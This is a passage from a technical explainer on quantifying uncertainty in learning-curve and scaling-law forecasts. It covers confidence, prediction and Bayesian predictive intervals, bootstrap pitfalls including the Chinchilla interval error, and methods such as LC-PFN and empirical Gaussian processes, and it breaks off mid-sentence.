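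This rough calculation assumes independent test sets. With Nadeau and Bengio's correction for overlap, testing noise would account for a range of about 4.2 points, which is still most of the band. The band would therefore be nearly as wide if all the classifiers were equally good. Its width at 400 training samples has no clear meaning unless the forecaster also states the test set's size. A hospital that tested its classifier on thousands of new patients would have much less of this noise.

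The splitting method also makes test sets smaller as training sets grow. With 280 samples, training on 30 leaves 250 for testing, while training on 210 leaves 70. This may explain why the fitted band is about as wide at 210 training samples as at 30, even though the mean error falls from about 25% to 10%.

Beleites and colleagues found that small test sets distorted the learning curve. They simulated Raman spectra (measurements of scattered light) for five types of blood and tumour cell, so they could test the same classifiers both by cross-validation within a dataset of up to 25 cells per type and on a very large separate test set. In one example, classifiers trained on 4 to 10 white blood cells were unusually good at recognising this type, but the cross-validated curve had two dips. Beleites and colleagues conclude that measuring a good classifier's performance usually requires 75 to 100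 test cases.

They also describe a case in which the scatter disappears. Suppose every classifier gives the same answer on any given case, whichever examples it was trained on. Each round of cross-validation tests every case once, so every round produces the same error rate. A band based on those rounds would have zero width, although the measured error would still depend on which few cases happened to be in the dataset.

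### Predicting percentiles directly

A forecaster can also predict percentiles without choosing a formula for them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* presents NeuNeu, a neural network that uses the early part of a language model's training run to predict the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the language model's later accuracy. Its inputs are the accuracies so far, the amount of computing between them, and the probabilities the language model gave to individual pieces of text.

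The researchers trained NeuNeu with a measure called pinball loss. If q is the predicted percentile, y the actual result and τ the percentile's level (0.9 for the 90th), then

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) otherwise

For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for each point by which the prediction is too low and 0.1 for each point by which it is too high. Raising the prediction slightly therefore lowers the expected loss, per point, by 0.9 times the chance that the result is above the prediction, and increases it by 0.1 times the chance that the result is below. These two effects cancel when 90% of results are below the prediction, which is the definition of the 90th percentile.

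NeuNeu's training data came from 144 runs, covering six sizes of language model and 24 sets of training text. Measuring accuracy on 66 tasks in each run gave 9,504 accuracy curves. NeuNeu then used the first 20% of each new run to forecast the rest, including runs from other families of models. Its predicted range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained 77.6% of the results, close to the intended 80%. A version without the text probabilities reached 74.6%. Coverage may be worse than these averages for distant points, and the method does not guarantee any level of coverage on new runs.

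Unlike a quartile band based on repeated runs at an anchor, NeuNeu's range reflects all the uncertainty about the later result that remains after the early part of the run. Two runs with similar beginnings can end differently because of noise or because their true curves differ. Pinball loss treats both cases alike because it depends only on the final accuracies. The training data could not have separated the two cases either, because it included only one random seed for each combination of model size and training text.

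Suppose that among runs with the same beginning, half have true curves that end at 60% accuracy and half at 70%, with noise with a standard deviation of one point. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is then about 59% to 71%, the same as if all the true curves ended at 65% and the noise had a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Watching the run for longer could shrink the range to less than three points in the first case, by showing which group the run belongs to, but wouldn't shrink it in the second. To find out which case applies, a researcher could train the same model from several seeds and compare the results.

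## Confidence intervals: how well the average curve is known

The quartile curves in the cancer study predict how widely individual results will scatter. A confidence interval around the fitted curve instead shows how precisely the measurements determine the true curve. Forecasters calculate it either with a formula based on how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameters move away from their best values, or with the bootstrap, which refits the curve to many random resamples of the runs. Both methods assume that the chosen curve family is correct.

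### Power laws without a floor

A power law without a floor is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the standard formula for straight-line fits applies. Let x be the logarithm of a training size. If the forecaster fits a line to m measurements by least squares, the estimated variance of the line's height at x is

variance of the fitted value = s² × (1/m + (x − x̄)² / Sxx)

Here x̄ is the average of the measured x values, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The estimated noise variance, s², is the sum of the squared gaps between the measurements and the line, divided by m − 2. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error of the fitted value.

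The term 1/m reflects uncertainty about the height of the line at its centre, x̄. The other term reflects uncertainty about the slope, which has no effect at x̄ but matters more further from it. The edges of the resulting band are a pair of hyperbolas, closest together near x̄ (Joyce, 2016, *Inferences for simple linear regression*).

Suppose there is one measurement at each of nine sizes, doubling from 100 to 25,600 examples. If x is the number of doublings above 100, it runs from 0 to 8, x̄ is 4 (1,600 examples) and Sxx is 60. The standard error is 0.33s at the centre and 0.61s at 25,600 examples. One million examples is 13.29 doublings above 100, or 9.29 from the centre, so the standard error there is s × √(1/9 + 9.29²/60) = 1.24s, about 3.7 times its value at the centre.

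The effect of an extra run depends heavily on where the forecaster adds it. A tenth measurement at 1,600 would leave the standard error at one million almost unchanged, while one at 51,200 would cut it by about 18%.

A single bad measurement can also shift a distant forecast. If the measured error at 25,600 is 10% too high, the forecast at one million rises by about 7%. If the measured error at 100 is 10% too high, the line becomes too steep and the forecast falls by about 5%. The formula allows for such errors only if they average zero, and they may not. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that small language models are more sensitive to their hyperparameters than large ones. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries only a few settings at each size will therefore tend to overstate the loss most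 for the smallest models, which makes the line too steep and the forecast too optimistic. The researchers needed 256 settings per size to get an accurate scaling law.

### The range for the next run

The company in the earlier example will train one network, so it needs a prediction interval. This adds the noise in that run to the uncertainty about the line:

variance of the next result around the forecast = s² × (1 + 1/m + (x − x̄)² / Sxx)

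Each interval is the fitted value plus or minus t times the square root of the matching variance. The multiplier t replaces 1.96 because s is an estimate. For a 95% interval from nine measurements, t is 2.36.

Suppose the fitted line is error = 2 × n^(−0.5) and s is 0.05, so that single results typically differ from the line by about 5% of their value. Converting back from logarithms gives these ranges:

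| Training size | Forecast error | 95% confidence interval for the curve | 95% prediction interval for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 5.0% | 4.8% to 5.2% | 4.4% to 5.7% |
| 25,600 | 1.25% | 1.16% to 1.34% | 1.09% to 1.44% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.200% | 0.173% to 0.232% | 0.166% to 0.242% |

At 1,600 examples the prediction interval is about three times as wide as the confidence interval, because noise is the main source of uncertainty. At one million, it is only about 1.3 times as wide, because uncertainty about the slope has become more important.

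Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a statistics course text, restricts both formulas to values of x within the range of the data, a condition that learning-curve forecasters routinely break. The bottom row of the table is far outside that range, so it holds only if the line continues that far. The prediction interval also depends strongly on the noise following a bell curve, but the confidence interval depends on this much less when there are many measurements.

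### Power laws with a floor

If the floor is unknown, forecasters can use an approximation based on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the sum of squared gaps curves around its minimum. The values of a, b and c at that minimum give the best fit. If moving away from them in some direction makes the sum rise steeply, the measurements determine the parameters closely in that direction. Many choices fit almost equally well in directions where the sum barely rises.

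The calculation has three steps:

1. For each measurement, work out how fast the curve's height at that size changes as each parameter changes. Put these rates in a table J, with one row per measurement and one column per parameter.
2. Calculate s² × (JᵀJ)⁻¹, where s² now divides the sum of squared gaps by m − 3. Near the minimum, JᵀJ is about half the Hessian, so inverting it turns steep directions into small variances and flat directions into large ones. The result contains the variance of each parameter and the covariances, which show how their errors go together.
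3. Work out the same rates of change at the size of interest and call them g. The variance of the forecast is gᵀ × (the table from step 2) × g.

*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) uses this last step to put 95% intervals around the extrapolated performance of models that process images and text.

If the earlier power law with a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 5% is measured once at each of the nine sizes, with noise of one percentage point, the standard errors are about 0.8 for a, 0.09 for b and 1.2 points for c. Errors in b and c have a correlation of about 0.9, because a steeper curve with a higher floor fits the measurements almost as well. At 1,600 examples the standard error of the curve is 0.4 points, because the parameter errors largely cancel there. Ignoring the covariances would give 3.9 points. At one million examples the forecast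 is 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 7.8% and a 95% prediction interval from 1.6% to 8.8%.

The method assumes the forecast changes in proportion to the parameters, which is reasonable when the parameter errors are small but can mislead when measurements are few or noisy. In the three-anchor example, moving the last measurement by one point either way changed the forecast from 6.3% to 3.2% or 8.8%. An interval symmetric around 6.3% can't represent this asymmetry.

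A poor choice of runs can also create flat directions. A popular formula for language models adds a power law in the number of weights, N, to a power law in the number of training tokens, D (a token is a word or part of a word):

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

If every run uses the same number of tokens per weight, N and D rise together, and when α and β are also similar, A and B are very hard to estimate separately. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* by comparing the width of the confidence interval for A with the width for a single coefficient that combines A and B. As α and β get closer, the ratio of the first width to the second grows at least in proportion to 1/|α − β|. In their experiments on models with 5 to 77 million weights, designs in which N and D did not rise together predicted held-out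 results better in 97.3% of comparisons.

### Two ranges on the same curves

Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, used the Hessian method to help researchers decide how many medical records to label. Two of their three datasets contained sentences about smoking from hospital discharge summaries, and the third contained waveforms. They chose training examples at random and by three active learning methods, which try to pick the most informative examples. The three datasets and four selection methods gave 12 learning curves, each averaged over 100 repetitions.

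They fitted a power law with a floor to the first five points of each curve, which covered 80 examples, and compared the forecast with the rest of the curve. They then added one point at a time and refitted, up to 992 examples for the smoking data and 480 for the waveforms, making 568 fits in total. In a fit to m points, they gave the j-th point a weight of j/m, so that later points counted more, because they expected performance at larger sizes to better predict the rest of the curve.

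The weighted fits had a lower average forecast error than Mukherjee and colleagues' unweighted method on 11 of the 12 curves and tied on the other. On one curve, the average error fell from 2.0 to 1.2 percentage points. Figueroa and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant. The consistency across curves is more convincing than their p-values, because their test treats the fits as independent even though successive fits to a curve share all but one of their points.

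The predicted confidence interval narrowed sharply as the fits used more data, while the spread of the observed results changed only slightly along the curves. For one of the smoking curves, a fit to six points gave a fairly wide interval that contained the later results. The interval was much narrower with 11 points and very narrow with 22. The extra points reduced epistemic uncertainty about the curve but had little effect on the aleatoric spread of the classifiers.

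A hospital would be overconfident if it used the narrow interval as a range for its own classifier. Each point on the curve was an average over 100 runs, so the noise around the fitted curve was far smaller than the noise in a single run. The 95% level is also only approximate, because the usual theory applies when less noisy measurements get more weight. In this fit, the weights rose with training size, although the noise hardly changed.

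### The bootstrap

The bootstrap needs no derivatives. The forecaster draws n runs at random with replacement from the original n, so some appear more than once and about 37% are left out. The forecaster then fits the curve to this resample, records the parameters and the forecast, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the recorded forecasts is a 95% confidence interval. The variation between resamples approximates the variation that repeating the whole experiment would produce. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) uses this method with 1,500 resamples and also plots the refitted parameters against one another to show which are correlated.

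With few runs, a resample may leave out sizes essential to the fit. An alternative is to keep every size and resample the residuals, the gaps between the measurements and the fitted curve. *M3* (2026), which presents a model of financial markets, does this 2,000 times with 20 losses, one for each combination of five model sizes and four amounts of data. The 90% interval for the model-size exponent runs from 0.28 to 0.49. The researchers caution that this interval depends on the assumed formula and does not capture variation between runs, since they trained each combination only once. The residuals contain some of that variation, but separating it from misfit requires repeated runs.

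In a "wild" bootstrap, the forecaster instead flips the sign of each residual at random, which keeps large residuals at the sizes where they occurred. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses this version with 4,000 resamples.

A bootstrap can't make up for a lack of data. With three measurements, one resample in nine contains the same point three times, so no line can be fitted to it, and the others can produce only four different lines. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats a bootstrap from three points as essentially degenerate and uses four points instead. For another fit in the same study, the standard error of the slope was 0.16 from the bootstrap and 0.13 from the standard formula.

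Some researchers draw subsets without replacement, which makes the interval too narrow. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) refits its formula to 100 random subsets, each containing 90% of the runs, and takes the narrow ranges as evidence that the estimates are stable. But any two subsets share most of their runs, so their fits are bound to be similar. If each subset contains a share f of the runs, the standard deviation of an average between subsets is √((1 − f)/f) times the correct standard error. With f = 0.9 this factor is one third, so the ranges would need to be about three times as wide to serve as ordinary confidence intervals. With f = 0.8 they would need to be about twice as wide.

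### The Chinchilla intervals

The best-known error in a scaling-law confidence interval is in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, an influential paper by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) on how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training data. They trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportions. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of computing as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights, and performed better on nearly every task.

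They estimated the best division in three ways. Each gave an exponent *a* (italicized to distinguish it from the a in the power law), where the best model size grows in proportion to (computing)^*a*. If *a* is 0.5, model size and data should grow equally. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the estimates from refitting to 100 samples, each containing 80% of the data.

| Method | Estimate of *a* | 80% interval |
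|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along the training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| Best model size at each of nine budgets | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Fitted formula for the loss | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

The third method used the formula with N and D given above, in which *a* = β/(α + β). Its interval was only 0.001 wide and did not overlap with either of the other two.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the third result. Hoffmann and colleagues had not published the data for their runs, so Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed it from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. They fitted the same formula to 240 runs and used 4,000 bootstrap resamples. Their estimate of *a* was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. A bell curve has 80% of its area within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, so the 80% interval is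 about 0.05 wide (2 × 1.28 × 0.018), roughly 50 times the width that Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

The width of a confidence interval falls with the square root of the number of runs. In the straight-line formula, repeating the whole set of runs r times multiplies both m and Sxx by r, which divides the variance by r and the width by √r. To make the interval 50 times narrower, a researcher would therefore need 50², or 2,500, times as many runs:

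240 × 2,500 = 600,000 runs

Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500 runs. The figure of 600,000 is rough, because they rounded the ends of the interval to three decimal places, so its true width could have been almost 0.002. Even at that width, they would have needed over 100,000 runs.

The cause was the optimiser, the software that searches for the best parameters. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) explains that the optimiser determines how close a fit gets to the minimum and which parameters it returns when several sets fit equally well. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed that the team had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of adding it up. Averaging leaves the minimum in the same place but makes the fitting error hundreds of times smaller, and optimisers commonly stop when the remaining slope or improvement falls below a fixed threshold. The team's optimiser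 therefore stopped too early, both in the original fit and in the bootstrap refits. The parameters hardly moved from their starting values, so the refits agreed with one another whatever data they used.

The early stop also affected the main estimate. The original parameters imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann and colleagues used 20. The corrected fit implies about 20, in line with their other two methods. For training runs with much larger budgets, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight, a tenfold range that the original narrow interval did not show.

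Reading data from the colours in a chart introduces errors, which might have widened the new interval. Sun and Xiao (2026) largely removed this objection in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*. Their software decoded 115 runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper that was stored as drawing instructions with exact coordinates. Their bootstrap interval for *a* was about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported 0.001, and their central estimate was about 0.50.

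Sun and Xiao could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the same converged solution instead of fitting each resample independently. This is a common way to save time, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* does it too. It should be harmless if the optimiser reaches the minimum for the new resample. If the optimiser stops close to where it started, the refits will agree even if the data barely constrain the parameters.

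The Chinchilla intervals were too narrow because of how the researchers computed them, not because of the curve family they chose. Besiroglu and colleagues kept the same formula and got an interval of plausible width by running the optimiser to the end. A forecaster can catch this kind of mistake by starting the refits from several points and comparing the bootstrap interval with the one from the Hessian. Neither check would reveal a wrong family, because every refit is still limited to curves from that family.

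## Predictive distributions: probabilities over whole curves

A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible result at a future training size or step, while a confidence interval gives only the two ends of a range. To calculate this distribution, a Bayesian forecaster starts with probabilities for whole curves, updates them with the measurements, and averages the forecasts of all the curves that are still plausible.

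### From a prior to a forecast

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a prior, which is the probability of each possible curve before any measurements. If the curves come from a formula with parameters θ, the prior is p(θ).
2. Work out the likelihood, which is the probability density of the measurements if a given curve were the true one. With bell-curve noise, each measurement contributes a factor that shrinks as its distance from the curve grows, and the likelihood is the product of these factors.
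3. Multiply the prior by the likelihood for every curve, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior, p(θ | data).
4. Average the forecasts of all the curves, weighting each by its posterior probability:

p(y | data) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The company with 1,600 labelled examples can do this by hand if it considers only the three power laws from the earlier table. The starting probabilities are the same as before, and the noise still has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The company then labels another 1,600 examples, trains a network on all 3,200, and measures an error of 9.5%.

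| Forecast at 25,600 | Prior | Curve at 3,200 | Likelihood of measuring 9.5% | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 25% | 7.0% | 0.04 | 2% |
| 6.3% | 50% | 8.5% | 0.63 | 58% |
| 8.8% | 25% | 10.0% | 0.87 | 40% |

The likelihoods leave out a constant factor, which cancels in step 3. For the middle curve, 0.50 × 0.63 is 0.315, and dividing by the sum of the three products (0.54) gives 58%.

The purchase pays off only if the error at 25,600 examples is below 7%. The chance of this is almost 100% under the lowest curve, 77% under the middle one and 4% under the highest. Weighting these by the prior gives 65%, and weighting by the posterior gives 48%, so the new measurement has lowered the chance that the purchase pays off from fairly good to about even.

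By the law of total variance, the variance of the forecast is the sum of the noise variance and the variance between the curves' forecasts, which reflects parameter uncertainty. The noise variance is 1 both before and after the new measurement. The variance between the curves' forecasts falls from 3.8 to 1.8 because the lowest curve now has a probability close to zero, so the total falls from 4.8 to 2.8. A curve with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the measurements, so the forecast can never include the true curve if it is not one of the company's three.

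### The log score

Researchers often grade predictive distributions with the log score, the natural logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual result. Higher scores are better. Suppose two bell-curve forecasts are both centred on an error of 6%, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 percentage points.

| Actual error | Log score of the narrow forecast | Log score of the wide forecast |
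|---|---|---|
| 6.2% | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| 8.0% | −8.2 | −2.1 |

The narrow forecast gains 1.3 when the result is close and loses 6.1 when it is not. With only these two possible results, the narrow forecast would have the better average only if the 8.0% result occurred less than about 18% of the time. Over many forecasts, no strategy has a better expected average than stating the true probabilities.

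A log score depends on the units of the errors. Writing them as fractions instead of percentages would add 4.6 to every score in the table, so only differences between scores on the same data are informative.

### Sums of growth formulas

A realistic prior covers infinitely many curves, which can't be listed in a table. In *Extrapolating Learning Curves of Deep Neural Networks*, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2014) used ten growth formulas to extrapolate the accuracy curves of 800 image classifiers. They first gave each formula a probability and averaged the forecasts, but this "over-confidently selected single imperfect models". A formula's posterior probability is relative to the other formulas, so a wrong one can get nearly all the probability by fitting slightly better than the rest.

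They therefore added the formulas together. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, used eleven formulas, including a power law with a floor (a ceiling here, because they predicted accuracy):

accuracy at step t = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + w₁₁f₁₁(t) + noise

The prior rules out negative weights and any curve that ends no higher than it starts, and it treats all other parameter values as equally plausible. The formulas have 36 parameters in total, so with the eleven weights and the noise variance there are 48 unknowns.

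To explore so many unknowns, they used Markov chain Monte Carlo. This algorithm takes random steps from one set of parameter values to another, with a rule for accepting steps that makes it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each set of values it visits is a sample, which gives one curve and one noise variance. The variance of the next result is then approximately

variance between the sampled curves + average of the sampled noise variances

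Domhan and colleagues used the forecasts to stop poor training runs. Every 30 epochs, they calculated the probability that a run would end up more accurate than the best network so far, and stopped the run if that probability was 5% or less. In one experiment, this cut the average time for a hyperparameter search from 40 hours to 18, and the networks it found were about as good.

The probabilities were much less reliable, at least in the first version. In Domhan and colleagues' 2014 tests, the 90% ranges contained only 30% of the final accuracies, with 59% falling below them and 11% above. They blamed their prior, which required curves to rise but poorly described how real curves flatten towards the end. They accepted the bias because a forecast that is too high only wastes computing on a poor run, while one that is too low can eliminate the best network. For someone deciding whether to pay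 for a longer run, forecasts that are too high would be the bigger problem because they would encourage wasteful spending.

### A Gaussian process for decaying curves

*Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Swersky, Snoek and Adams, 2014) uses a Gaussian process to put a prior directly on the heights of the curve. The heights at any set of steps then have a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the heights at any two steps, and so determines which shapes are plausible.

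Swersky and colleagues assumed that the loss decays roughly exponentially towards an unknown final value. They built the kernel from curves of the form e^(−λt), each of which decays at its own rate λ. Averaging over all rates, with weights ψ(λ) from a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, gives

k(t, t′) = ∫ e^(−λt) e^(−λt′) ψ(λ) dλ = (β / (t + t′ + β))^α

Setting t′ equal to t gives the prior variance of the curve around its final value. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the standard deviation is 1 at the start, 0.16 at step 10 and 0.05 at step 100. The curve must therefore settle toward its final value, but the slow rates in the mixture make the typical distance shrink as a power of t instead of exponentially. The model adds a variance σ² at each measured step to allow for noise.

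A second Gaussian process links the final losses of different runs, so it tends to predict similar final losses for runs with similar hyperparameters. The program can then pause a run, try other settings, and return to the first run if it still looks promising. In tests on three simpler kinds of model, it found good settings with less training than a standard search did.

The formulas for a Gaussian process's forecast have a property that matters for narrow ranges. If y holds the measurements, m their prior means, K their covariances with one another, K\* their covariances with the future point, and K\*\* the prior variance there, then

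mean = prior mean + K\* K⁻¹ (y − m)

variance = K\*\* − K\* K⁻¹ K\*ᵀ

The measured values y appear in the mean but not in the variance, so for a fixed kernel and noise variance, the width of the range depends on where the forecaster measured and not on the results. A run with a strange shape gets the same width of range as a run that follows the assumed shape closely, if both are measured at the same points. The results affect the width only if the forecaster uses them to estimate the kernel parameters and noise variance.

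Domhan and colleagues asked Swersky's group about the method and reported that it had not yet worked well for deep neural networks, possibly because it allows only one type of curve. Swersky and colleagues suggest trying more flexible priors for curves that do not decay exponentially.

### Sharing information between hyperparameter settings

Domhan's method starts from scratch with each run and needs a substantial part of the curve. Klein, Falkner and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Curve Prediction with Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on the curves of earlier runs so that it could predict a new curve from the hyperparameters alone. For each hyperparameter setting, the network outputs a final accuracy, the parameters and weights of five growth formulas, and a noise variance. The network is Bayesian, meaning that it has a probability distribution over its own weights. Klein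 and colleagues sampled from this distribution by Monte Carlo, and each sample is a slightly different network that predicts a slightly different curve.

They let the noise depend on the hyperparameters because, when they trained 40 settings ten times each with different seeds, the noise variance differed between settings by orders of magnitude. A single value would have been far too large for some settings and far too small for others.

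They then tested forecasts of completely unseen curves on four sets of training runs, with and without the growth formulas. The formulas improved the average log score on three of the sets, for example from 0.50 to 0.80 for simple networks that read handwritten digits. On the fourth set, the formulas brought the central forecasts closer to the results, almost halving the average squared error. But the probabilities around those forecasts became worse, and the log score fell from 2.34 to 1.39.

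Klein and colleagues also tested a Gaussian process with Swersky's kernel on partly finished curves. Its central forecasts were competitive, but its log scores showed overconfidence, especially when it was given only a short part of the curve. They suspected that the assumption of exponential decay was too rigid and that its predictions became too narrow after a few measurements. They also removed a rule from Domhan's program that forced the predicted final accuracy above the latest measurement, because the rule made forecasts unstable when curves were noisy.

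### LC-PFN: learning to forecast from artificial curves

Monte Carlo sampling can take a minute or more per forecast, which is inconvenient for someone who wants a new forecast after every epoch of every run. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023), Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues moved almost all the computation to a single training phase. Their system, LC-PFN, is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. It takes the first part of a learning curve as input and directly outputs the predictive distribution for later steps.

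They trained it only on artificial curves. Each is a weighted sum of three formulas for accuracy at step t, with random parameters:

- a power law, c − a × t^(−α)
- the Janoschek curve, α − (α − β) × e^(−κt^δ), which can rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again
- an inverse logarithm, c − a / log(t + 1)

The researchers kept only curves that stay between 0 and 1 and end higher than they start, then added noise with a typical standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. They could not reuse Domhan's prior because its parameters have no limits, so they couldn't draw random curves from it, and almost all its probability belongs to impossible curves, such as ones with accuracies above 100%. They added more formulas but found no significant improvement.

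In training, the network is given an artificial curve up to a random step and predicts the later values. It divides the range of possible accuracies into 1,000 bins and gives a probability to each. The loss is the negative log score, which falls as the network gives more probability to the actual values.

This loss pushes the network towards the correct predictive distribution. Suppose that 70% of the artificial curves with a certain beginning end above 80% accuracy. Because the curves come from the prior, this share is also the posterior probability of that outcome. If the network gives the outcome a probability q, its average loss is −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q). That is 0.69 for q = 0.5, 0.61 for q = 0.7 and 0.76 for q = 0.9, and the minimum is at exactly 0.7. In general,

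average loss = a constant + average gap between the true and predicted distributions

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proved this relationship. The network therefore never has to calculate a likelihood or estimate a curve's parameters. Its predicted ranges include both noise and uncertainty about the curve, since both affect the values it learns to predict.

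Adriaensen and colleagues compared LC-PFN with Monte Carlo sampling on 10,000 new artificial curves, using the same prior for both. The log scores below are for forecasts made from the first 10%, 40% and 80% of each curve.

| Method | 10% seen | 40% seen | 80% seen | Seconds per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, best version | 1.642 | 2.285 | 2.486 | 103 |
| LC-PFN, small version | 1.654 | 2.347 | 2.493 | 0.006 |
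| LC-PFN, largest version | 1.758 | 2.403 | 2.519 | 0.050 |

The claim of "over 10,000 times faster" applies to small versions such as the one in the table, which is about 17,000 times faster than the best Monte Carlo version. The largest version is about 2,000 times faster. It took eight hours to train, about as long as 280 Monte Carlo forecasts take, but the researchers had to train it only once.

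LC-PFN can beat Monte Carlo despite being an approximation because Monte Carlo is also approximate unless it runs for a very long time. When the researchers let Monte Carlo run far longer, its scores kept improving but were still slightly worse than LC-PFN's after 20,000 times the runtime. They estimated that Monte Carlo would need several hours per forecast to overtake LC-PFN.

Artificial curves from the prior are the easiest test, because the true curve is always in the assumed family. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore also tested the largest version of LC-PFN on 20,000 real curves, 5,000 from each of four collections. These came from several kinds of neural network, trained on tables, images, text and protein sequences. LC-PFN did about as well as Monte Carlo with the same prior on one collection and better on the other three, in both log score and squared error. For one of those three,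 the main comparison covered only the better training runs, and Monte Carlo beat LC-PFN on the poor ones. These results are average ranks, which show how often one method beat another but not by how much. They also don't show how often the predicted ranges contained the actual result.

The choice of prior mattered on NAS-Bench-201, a collection of image classifiers, where Monte Carlo with Domhan's original eleven formulas did best when given only a small part of the curve. When the researchers used LC-PFN to stop poor runs early, it found good networks two to six times as fast on 45 of 53 tasks, but it failed on all three NAS-Bench-201 tasks, as did simpler stopping rules. The researchers think the cause was a bend in these curves unlike any in the prior. Later networks like LC-PFN have trained on artificial curves with breaks.

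### Priors learned from past curves

An organisation that has trained many similar models can take its prior from their curves instead of choosing formulas. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, estimate the mean and kernel of a Gaussian process from past curves f₁ to f_S:

m(t) = average of fᵢ(t)

k(t, t′) = average of [fᵢ(t) − m(t)] × [fᵢ(t′) − m(t′)]

Suppose past runs averaged 70% accuracy after 5 epochs, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 80% after 50 epochs, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.6. If a new run reaches 75% after 5 epochs, the forecast for epoch 50 is 80 + 0.6 × (4/5) × 5, or 82.4%, with a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − 0.6²), or 3.2 points. A run that reached only 55% after 5 epochs, which is very unusual by past standards, would get a lower forecast but the same standard deviation.

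Past curves are often incomplete because someone stopped the run early. To fill the gaps, Lin and colleagues repeatedly estimate the missing parts from the current mean and kernel, allowing for uncertainty, and then recalculate both. They also blend in a standard kernel that takes over far from the past data. Without it, the range would shrink to the noise alone at steps that no past curve covered, making the forecast look most certain where it had the least evidence.

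They tested the method on LCBench, which has 2,000 training runs of 50 epochs on each of 35 datasets. For each dataset, they set aside 1,000 curves for testing and built the prior from the rest, after cutting 40% of those curves short at random points. They compared the method with LC-PFN, a fitted power law, and a baseline that repeats the last measured value.

The researchers graded the central forecasts by their error and the whole distributions by the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. CRPS is the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative probability and the outcome's, which is 0 below the actual result and 1 above it, added up over all values. Lower scores are better. The table gives average ranks among the four methods, where 1 is best.

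| Part of curve seen | Error rank, Empirical GP | Error rank, LC-PFN | CRPS rank, Empirical GP | CRPS rank, LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 2.14 | 1.03 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 2.06 | 1.54 | 1.63 |
| 90% | 1.57 | 2.89 | 1.89 | 2.97 |

The learned prior had the lowest error on every dataset when only 10% of the curve was visible. At 40%, it had a lower error than LC-PFN on 25 of the 35 datasets and a better CRPS on 21. On one income dataset, its error was 4.6, compared with 1.8 for LC-PFN and 3.2 for repeating the last value. At 90%, repeating the last value had the best average rank on both measures. The fitted power law ranked last almost everywhere.

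LC-PFN was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was given only the beginning of each test curve, while the learned prior came from up to 1,000 other runs on the same dataset. The results are good evidence that such runs are worth using, but weaker evidence that a Gaussian process is the best way to use them.

Lin and colleagues also describe their method as better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities more closely match how often things happen. CRPS alone can't establish this, because a forecast's score can improve just from a more accurate centre. CRPS also penalises overconfidence only mildly. In the earlier example with a result of 8.0%, the narrow forecast has a CRPS of 1.7 and the wide one 1.2, a much smaller penalty than under the log score. Coverage would be a more direct check, but they do not report it.

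### When misfit counts as noise

These methods also have to estimate the noise, and many of them use a single variance σ² for the whole curve. Suppose a forecaster holds the curve fixed and looks for the noise variance v that makes M measurements most likely. If rᵢ is the gap between measurement i and the curve, the logarithm of the likelihood is

−(M/2) × ln(v) − (r₁² + … + r_M²) / (2v) + a constant

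This is highest when v equals the average squared gap, which is also where Domhan and colleagues start their sampler. But these gaps include misfit as well as noise, as in the earlier example of a curve that missed by two points. As *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023) shows, the result is on average

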